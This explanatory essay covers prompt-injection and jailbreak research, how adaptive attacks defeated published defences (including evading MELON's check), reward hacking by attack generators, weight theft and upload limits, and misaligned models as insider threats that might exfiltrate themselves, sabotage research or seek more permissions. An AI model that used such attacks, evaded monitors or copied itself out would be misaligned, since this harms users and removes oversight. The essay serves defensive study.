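These early examples mostly involved a person typing to a model. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which that person is the victim, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Companies had begun connecting models to search engines, documents and email, so an attacker could plant text where a model would find it, without touching the victim's computer. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and it responded to instructions there that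 the user couldn't see.

Greshake and colleagues borrowed their analysis from computer security. They argued that a model reading untrusted text is like a computer running a stranger's program. They checked the established categories of cyberattack and found a version of each, including data theft, fraud and denial of service. An email assistant that reads and sends messages could spread a worm, because a planted instruction could make it send the same instruction to the user's contacts. Such attacks take much less skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, since the attacker only has to write sentences.

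Alignment researchers had their own shock in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that jailbreaks could be generated automatically. Writing them by hand took ingenuity, and earlier attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. The team used a computer search to find strings of characters that made models likely to comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. These strings were the language model's equivalent of adversarial examples. They elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model whose weights the search could use. Strings developed on open models also worked on commercial models that the team could reach only through public interfaces. They succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% against Anthropic's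 Claude.

Zou and colleagues used "aligned" narrowly, for models trained not to produce harmful content, but they expected their results to apply to other alignment goals. They doubted that developers could keep repairing models that were already able to produce such content. The best defences for image classifiers were slow, made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, and stopped only a narrow range of attacks, so hardly anyone used them.

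The team was a sign of the two communities coming together. It included people from Carnegie Mellon University, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, much as a security researcher warns a software company about a flaw.

### Training the model, or limiting what it can do

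Most early defences were meant to make the model better at resisting attacks. Some developers collected attacks and trained the model to continue with the user's task when it encountered one. Others added reminders to the prompt or used a second model as a filter. These methods reduce the number of attacks that succeed, but they can't guarantee that an attack will fail. Willison objects that an attacker will look for whatever still works. A website that stopped only 99% of SQL injections would soon be breached by someone who found the rest, and a filter that catches 99% of known prompt injections has the same weakness.

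The other approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes manipulate the model, and to design the surrounding software so that this does little damage. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible defence that did not simply add more AI. CaMeL develops his 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that can use tools and have a second model, which has no tools, read it instead.

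Suppose Anna asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The model with tools sees only this request. It writes a short program to fetch the email, get an address from it, and send the reminder to that address. The other model reads the email and returns the address. Instructions in the email cannot add a step to the program, because it is complete before any model reads the email.

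They could still corrupt a value. A planted sentence might make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The DeepMind team pointed out that Willison's original design did not prevent this. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where every value came from. The address came from an email, which a stranger could have written, so a security rule applies. CaMeL sends the reminder if Anna already trusts the address, and otherwise it can ask her first.

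This protection covers actions, but the text a model writes can still be wrong. If Anna asks CaMeL for a summary, the reading model might still include the pancake recipe. Somebody also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date. People who face constant requests for approval start approving everything. The DeepMind team wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved.

CaMeL can also make an agent less useful, because a plan written in advance cannot respond to what the agent discovers later. He and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. CaMeL reduced the average share of known attacks that hijacked the model from 33.3% to 1.7%, but the share of user tasks the model completed while under attack also fell, from 44.5% to 37.1%. With no attack in progress, task completion fell from 61.9% to 57.7%, although a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost nothing without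 attacks. The attacks came from a fixed list, so the results don't show how well CaMeL would resist an attacker who studied it.

Other designs make the same trade. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, which recommends building agents that are deliberately unable to take on arbitrary tasks. Willison has also warned against the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these at once unless a person approves its actions. Fogel considers both rules useful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three. He also described cases in which a list of approved commands helped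 the attacker because it included the ones the attack needed.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers reported attack success rates close to zero for many published defences. Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy because they usually used either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program that wasn't adapted to the defence.

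Since the nineteenth century, security practitioners have conventionally assumed that the enemy knows how the system works. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. Researchers on adversarial examples had learned to test defences against such attackers after simple variations of known attacks broke one published defence after another. Nasr and colleagues thought testing of language models had fallen below the standard of a decade earlier.

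They chose 12 defences and, for each, the attack they thought most likely to work. In some attacks, a language model proposed a text, received a score for how close it came to succeeding, and tried again. One version adjusted the attacking model's weights after each round, and another kept the best texts and generated variations of them. They also used the mathematical method behind Zou's search, but found it less reliable. Finally, they ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that researchers use as automatic graders can themselves be manipulated.

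| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack it should stop | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% for each |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
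| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

Meta SecAlign had let through only 2% of attacks in a standard fixed test. The attack on another defence, MELON, is the clearest example of how an attacker adapts. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent attempts the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because the action probably came from planted text. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. When the attacker did know, the search found instructions that took effect only when the agent was not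 summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on the tasks its inventors had used. Conditions also favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see how confident each filter was in its verdicts. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still worth having against casual attackers. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences tested, all of which relied in some way on a model's ability to recognise or resist an attack. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting that ability alone, but little evidence about designs that limit an agent's actions.

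According to the study, the most that an experiment can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A low attack success rate is informative only if capable people tried hard to raise it.

### Attack rates in late 2026

Developers of the leading models now publish how often attacks succeed, and the rates for direct attacks are very low. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on tests with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find attacks. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The average success rate was 3.77% for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that an agent processes. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).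 The remaining 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, but this may or may not be an improvement, since the two sets of tests may differ.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection.

A rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is, because attackers can try more than once. Suppose that each attempt has an independent chance p = 0.0287 of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

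1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which passes 50% at 24 attempts and reaches about 95% at 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. In early 2026, persistent attackers got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own documentation. The percentages also come from developers' test environments, and none of them is the probability that a given company will suffer a breach.

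### Does training on more attacks make agents easier to hijack?

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report from November 2026, suggested that defensive training could backfire. Agents that developers had retrained on a larger collection of attacks "came out easier to hijack in three of four tests" (Zorz, 2026). The report covers *PIPETTE*, a study by He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology.

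He and colleagues used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack small models on 560 practice tasks. Each program is a language model that is rewarded when its attack works. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack that were absent from both copies' training. PISmith was the better attacker, but training on its collection produced the weaker defence. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 47.5% of tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 27.5%.

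The team repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method:

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
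| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and with 40 tasks even that could be partly due to chance. Zorz explains that the tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the team picked ones on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. More importantly, the comparison is between two trained agents, so it does not show that a trained agent did worse than it would have without training.

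It also doesn't show that large collections are harmful. He and his colleagues built their own attack program, which collected more attacks than either of the others, with 8,299 against Qwen3-4B. Agents trained on that collection had the lowest hijacking rates in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. The team thinks the variety of attacks lowered the rates, although the collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled their attacks.

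PISmith and RL-Hammer tended to find one trick that worked, such as announcing that the user's task was already complete, and repeat it. Both had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues call this reward hacking. A standard alignment problem had appeared in a security tool and weakened the defence the tool was supposed to improve. The new program sorts attacks by how they redirect the agent, and gives extra reward only for a successful attack that earlier ones do not explain.

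How a model trains on the attacks also matters, because an agent can learn to abandon its work whenever a text looks suspicious. This stops the attack but fails the user. After Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate safe behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. The full method from He et al. avoids this by teaching the agent to check what it has just read for instructions and to confirm that each planned action serves a goal the user set before acting. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

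The full method also did well against attack programs that rewrote their texts up to about 250 times per task. The most effective program had hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 92.5% of the 40 tasks, even though OpenAI had trained the model to rank instructions by their source. After the new training, the rate fell to 10%, and rates across the three models tested this way ranged from zero to 10%.

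Those rates depend on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, whereas He and colleagues' best attack hijacked a version built on Llama-3.1-8B on 12.5% of tasks. The same attack succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks against that model with no defence, so most of the apparent security came from a weak attack or from a model too limited to carry out the attacker's task. He and colleagues used a small model to write the attacks and gave it no information about their own defence. Their new method has therefore passed a serious test, but it has not yet been put through the hardest one by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

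### Would a fully aligned model be immune?

Even a fully aligned assistant could follow the stranger's instruction and give Anna a pancake recipe she did not intend to get. It has to work out what she wants from a text that the stranger helped to write, so it could have the right goal and still be wrong about who wrote a sentence, just as a loyal clerk may pay a forged invoice.

He and colleagues describe successful injections as confusion about where an instruction came from. They note that if a user pointed out the planted text and said to ignore it, even an untrained agent could often do so and finish the task. This suggests that many hijacked agents fail more because they don't know an instruction's source than because they aren't trying to serve the user. Some planted instructions also look reasonable. One that got past a filter in Nasr and colleagues' tests was disguised as an office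 policy on record-keeping, and a good assistant would follow a real policy of that kind.

Better judgement would help a great deal. An agent can treat everything it reads as information and accept new goals only from the user, which is the rule He and colleagues train agents to follow. But users sometimes want an agent to take instructions from what it reads. If Anna tells her assistant to do whatever her landlord's latest email asks, the email's instructions are legitimate if the landlord sent it. Even a well-intentioned agent would need a way to check that, such as a digital signature or a telephone call.

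Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty. An aligned model can refuse every request it recognises as harmful, but a user can lie about the purpose, for example by claiming to be researching a novel. A safety inspector and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and a model that cannot tell them apart must either help both or refuse both.

The case for immunity is stronger for the strings that Zou and colleagues found. A meaningless string gives the model no false information about the user or the request, so a model that had reliably learned what its developers wanted would have no reason to change its answer. The strings worked because training had produced refusals that held for ordinary inputs but failed on strange ones. More thorough alignment should remove that weakness, although no developer could test every possible string to confirm it.

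A fully aligned model would be immune to prompt injection by definition if "fully aligned" included never mistaking an outsider's wishes for the user's. But developers would then have to solve prompt injection before they could call any model aligned. Immunity also would not prove alignment, since a model that ignored every planted instruction could still pursue a goal of its own.

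## Why did alignment researchers start to worry about stolen models?

Alignment researchers started to worry about stolen models because a thief who copies a model's weights can get rid of every precaution its developer took. A developer may filter what the model writes, watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who try it, but these measures run on the developer's computers and are not copied with the weights. The weights do include the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can remove it with some further training.

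Theft could also leave less time for caution. Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals and plans to spend six months of that year testing its newest model. If a rival steals the model, the laboratory loses its lead and has to either skip the tests or let the rival release the model first.

This argument rests on the assumptions that the thief is less careful than the victim and that the victim would have used its lead for caution. If a laboratory would have spent the whole year building something more powerful, the theft would still cost it a great deal of money but would reduce public safety less.

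### How the argument spread

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early alignment research, wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and others to attack the leading AI projects. They thought theft could put advanced AI in malicious or incautious hands, and could also speed up a race and leave too little time for alignment research. They described this as a common view among people who had studied the subject for several years.

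Their post was written mainly to attract recruits. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success, because good candidates could earn six or seven figures in more conventional jobs. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks could use between 3 and 15 such experts at the time. They thought the number would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75.

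In April 2023, the argument reached a much larger audience through 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, which went out in a newsletter to hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Staff at AI laboratories had told the organisation that security jobs were important and hard to fill.

By then, many alignment plans depended on security. A plan in which the leading developer slows down, or keeps a dangerous model unreleased, works only if nobody else can get the model. If a model can't be kept secret, researchers need to know early, because they would have to rely on something else, such as treaties between states.

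### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, turned the worry into an engineering problem. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its acknowledgments include Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2016 that alignment and security were the same problem, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team.

RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of everything that makes a model expensive to develop. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

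The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords or attacking out-of-date software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among the job applicants, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking in with guns. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

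The experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two stronger ones. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore overlook them entirely. RAND then defined a security level for each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
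|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
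| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A thief needs only one route, so strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security does not help if a forgotten copy of the weights is on a poorly protected machine.

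RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

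### A limit on outgoing data

Most secrets are small. A password file or a set of plans can leave a building in seconds, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If S is the size of the file and r is the fastest rate at which data can leave the data centre, copying the whole file takes at least

t = S / r.

Copying a one-terabyte model out through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second takes 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes nearly 116 days. Defenders have at least that long to notice the theft, because these times assume the thief uses the entire connection and leaves no capacity for customers.

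The calculation is the same whether the sender is a foreign spy, a bribed employee or a misaligned model copying itself to another computer. A defence at the connection can work without identifying the sender or the motive, so the same defence can serve both communities. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* justified the same containment measures by the danger that a stolen model would help somebody make weapons of mass destruction and the danger that a model would escape during internal use.

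A limit on uploads has to leave room for the answers a company sends its customers. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined whether a useful limit could do so. He reasoned that a company's best model would probably not write vastly more text than it had read in training, because if demand were that high, the company would do better to train a better model.

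Suppose that a model has N weights, each stored in 16 bits, so that the file takes up 16N bits. Under a rule of thumb common at the time, developers train such a model on about 20N tokens. Suppose it also writes 20N tokens for customers over its working life. At 16 bits per token, that comes to

20N × 16 = 320N bits,

which is 20 times the size of the file. A thief who secretly controlled 5% of the traffic could eventually take everything.

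Greenblatt's remedy was to compress the answers. The company puts a weaker model, one that would do little harm if stolen, outside the protected data centre. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, and the data centre sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. In Greenblatt's optimistic case, each token then takes 0.1 bits on average, so the total is

20N × 0.1 = 2N bits,

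or an eighth of the file. Even a thief with all the traffic for the model's whole working life could not get a complete copy.

Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to enter the building and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He later became somewhat less hopeful because developers had begun releasing smaller models, which take less time to steal. However, newer models do much of their work in reasoning text that the company does not have to send to the customer.

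A commenter on the post described how a thief might steal a model slowly, by leaking a little data in each conversation. At 128 bytes per conversation, stealing a 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years with 10 million conversations a month, but less than six months with a billion. The limit on outgoing data therefore has to apply to the total across all conversations, since no single conversation would look suspicious.

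The security experts RAND consulted disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A year later, Anthropic introduced such limits. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company expected the limits to become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its system would still struggle to finish copying a model before being noticed. Setting the limits had also forced the company to learn what data normally left its network.

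The idea has since drawn in more security researchers. In 2026, Rinberg published a follow-up to Greenblatt's post with four co-authors, including Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking other people's defences, and Keri Warr of Anthropic. An earlier paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), addresses thieves who hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Its method estimates how likely it is that each token really came from the claimed model. A company can use the deviations from the expected output to calculate the most information that could be leaking.

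This check can catch only one of the two communities' adversaries. It can catch an intruder who has altered the software that runs the model, because the altered answers differ from what the model would have written. A model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour would pass the check, since it did write those answers. A limit on total output still applies to both.

### The SL5 standard and the level developers have reached

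In March 2026, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of detailed requirements for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for several years, with expertise ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from the leading laboratories. That is already more than the 75 Zabel and Muehlhauser had called plausible for 2029, although many of these engineers would have worked in security anyway.

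Under the draft, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so the weights stay safe even if every alarm fails. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. They also acknowledge that the limit works only if a model is much larger than the output it needs to send.

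The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. It relies on the defences against states to cover much of this danger, and leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions. The overlap is useful but incomplete, because a model could sabotage a laboratory's research without sending any data out.

Thiergart doubts that any containment can hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. In her 2025 talk, she argued that strong containment would still allow time to find better solutions. She also thought security would remain necessary if China's laboratories caught up, because close rivals have more reason to sabotage each other. If AI systems were doing most of the research by then, a laboratory hit by one well-timed attack might never recover its position.

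Developers have said little about where they stand on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories had just finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4 while some were far behind. That month, Anthropic reported that it was protecting its weights against non-state attackers by limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions. This is roughly the aim of SL3, though Anthropic did not claim to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5, the highest level, achievable by 2028 or 2029, so for now a determined major power could probably steal a leading model.

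### Copying a model without its weights

A rival does not need to steal the weights if it can learn how the laboratory made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to this know-how. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who learned two years' worth of methods would need only about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance.

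Limits on outgoing data are useless for protecting insights, because a valuable method may fit into a few lines of code or a remark over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which insights can leak, and the experts they consulted considered the human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each researcher knows only part of the whole. Their two lowest levels of protection are ordinary good practice, and most leading developers may already have reached them. The top two could require laboratories to restrict their researchers' travel and conversations.

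Distillation is another way to copy a model. A company sends a rival's model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It does not copy the weights, and the imitator still needs its own computers and a model to train. But the victim sells the answers as its product, so it cannot block them by limiting outgoing data without shutting down its business.

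In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

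The companies reportedly reached the American models through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Some companies also collected the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. MiniMax used prompt injection to try to persuade Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

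The advisory describes DeepSeek as copying GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or they may have combined several campaigns. The error does not disprove the general charge, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

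The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to customers they suspect of copying their models. Altered answers would make copying less profitable, but a developer that suspected the wrong customer would secretly give an honest user worse answers. Alignment researchers who want models to be reliably honest have a reason to dislike this tactic, even if they share the agencies' concern about the race.

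### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to about 40 organisations, to help them repair their systems. A few people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

The users who gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos do not seem to have needed much skill. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's habits from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed the model's online location. They then used the model regularly, though apparently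 not for cyberattacks.

The evidence for this is fairly good but comes from few sources. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, and the other outlets mostly repeated its account. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

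None of these reports describes anyone taking the weights, although some headlines called the incident a leak of the model. The group used Mythos Preview on computers that other people controlled, so Anthropic could still cut them off and any safeguards on the service still applied. Neither control would have constrained a thief who had the weights. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune, without offering evidence, that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. More plausibly, he also said that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, so some unauthorised use was "bound to happen".

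A limit on outgoing data would have made no difference, because the group wanted answers from the model and took no large file. Better control over suppliers might have stopped them. Two years earlier, RAND's list of attacks had included ones involving suppliers with access to information.

### Does guarding the laboratories solve the right problem?

Some security practitioners complain that "AI security" has come to mean keeping China from stealing American models. That is only one of three jobs the phrase can describe, and it does little to protect a hospital or bank whose chatbot follows instructions hidden in a document. RAND left corrupted training data and most prompt injection out of its report because they are rarely steps in stealing weights.

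These critics also worry that once governments treat AI as a strategic asset, their pressure could bring more secrecy, more power for a few companies and faster deployment at greater risk. Governments that feared strong encryption applied similar pressure in the 1990s, when they asked for special access to encrypted messages, although any such opening could also let in criminals.

People who want to protect laboratories can reply that a stolen model threatens everyone else too, since the thief may use it to attack the same hospitals and banks. The two jobs also overlap more than the complaint suggests. Thiergart and colleagues require laboratories to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, and concede that the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers. So a laboratory at the highest level has the same unsolved problem as the bank. The complaint is still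 fair about money and attention, because a specialist who works for five years on designing weight enclaves is not working on the chatbots people already use.

It is also possible that the larger danger comes from people who don't need to steal a model. Customers can misuse a model they have paid for, and a company or government can misuse one it owns. Security against theft doesn't stop an owner from misusing a model, and may even strengthen the owner's position by ensuring that nobody else has a comparable one. But a developer can monitor how customers use a model, repair a safeguard or close an account, and it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on security alone than for neglecting it.

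Secrecy also conflicts with alignment researchers' habit of arguing in public. They often need access to a model's weights to study how it works, but the SL5 draft allows such study only inside the enclaves, which would exclude most outside researchers. Compartmentalisation would make it harder for colleagues to notice a mistake. Thiergart thinks that the extreme form found in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

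A laboratory can reduce this conflict by protecting some secrets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it might protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how only at the second. It could then secure the weights and still publish what it learned about making models safe. This works less well when a finding makes a model both safer and more capable, and someone in the laboratory then has to decide whether to publish it.

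Espionage could reduce the danger in some cases. A laboratory that knows its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety, and states might use spies to check whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down. But a spy who learns how far a rival has got does much less damage than one who steals the model. Stronger protection for the weights would prevent the theft without necessarily stopping spies from learning about a rival's progress.

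## Is a misaligned model an insider threat?

Like a human insider, a misaligned model is dangerous because it can cause harm using access that its owner gave it. Employers and governments have spent decades trying to limit the harm that human insiders cause. Some of their methods also work on models, but others depend on things specific to people, such as the fear of losing a job.

### How organisations handle human insiders

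*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person whom an organisation trusts with access to valuable things, such as data, money and buildings, and who breaks that trust in a way that could do harm. Insiders have an advantage over outside attackers because they already have this access and know how the defences work. Most known insiders joined without hostile plans and turned against their employer later.

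Personnel security, the field that deals with this risk, begins with vetting applicants before they are hired. Employers check an applicant's identity, criminal record and work history, and sometimes look for debts that someone could use to pressure them. After hiring, employers try to give each person only the access their job requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. This is hard to maintain because people who change jobs within an organisation often keep their old access, a problem known as privilege creep.

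Many employers require a second person to approve the most sensitive actions. A software engineer, for example, may need a colleague to approve new code before it can handle customers' data. Employers also monitor staff for unusual behaviour and give colleagues a confidential way to report concerns. They rely on deterrence too, since people who expect to be caught and dismissed or arrested are less likely to attempt wrongdoing.

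Martin and Mercer admit that many of these practices have little evidence behind them. Psychological screening is an example, since traits such as narcissism and psychopathy raise the risk only slightly. Anyone who adapts personnel security practices for AI is therefore using methods that may not work even on people.

### Extending the idea to AI

In January 2025, the British defence think tank RUSI published *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Paul Martin, who used to run the UK government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. In it they first compared AI systems with insiders, arguing that the definition of an insider also covers AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". They complained that security practitioners were mostly not thinking about AI, and that AI experts were mostly not thinking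 about insiders.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, they looked for AI equivalents of the usual measures:

| Measure for people | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| CV and references | The developer's published description of the model, and its reputation with users |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems |
| Checks on debts and associates | Checks on the training data and on the values the developer trained into the model |
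| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and consistency |
| Reports from colleagues | Models from other companies that check its work |
| Deterrence | Warnings to outsiders who might plant or recruit an AI insider |

They also expected AI systems to gain more access over time, as people do. For instance, a system might tell a manager that it cannot finish its work without more permissions.

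Martin and Mercer had thin evidence that AI insiders already existed: laboratory experiments and a news story about a robot that persuaded 12 other robots to leave a showroom. Both accepted that none of this required an intention to deceive.

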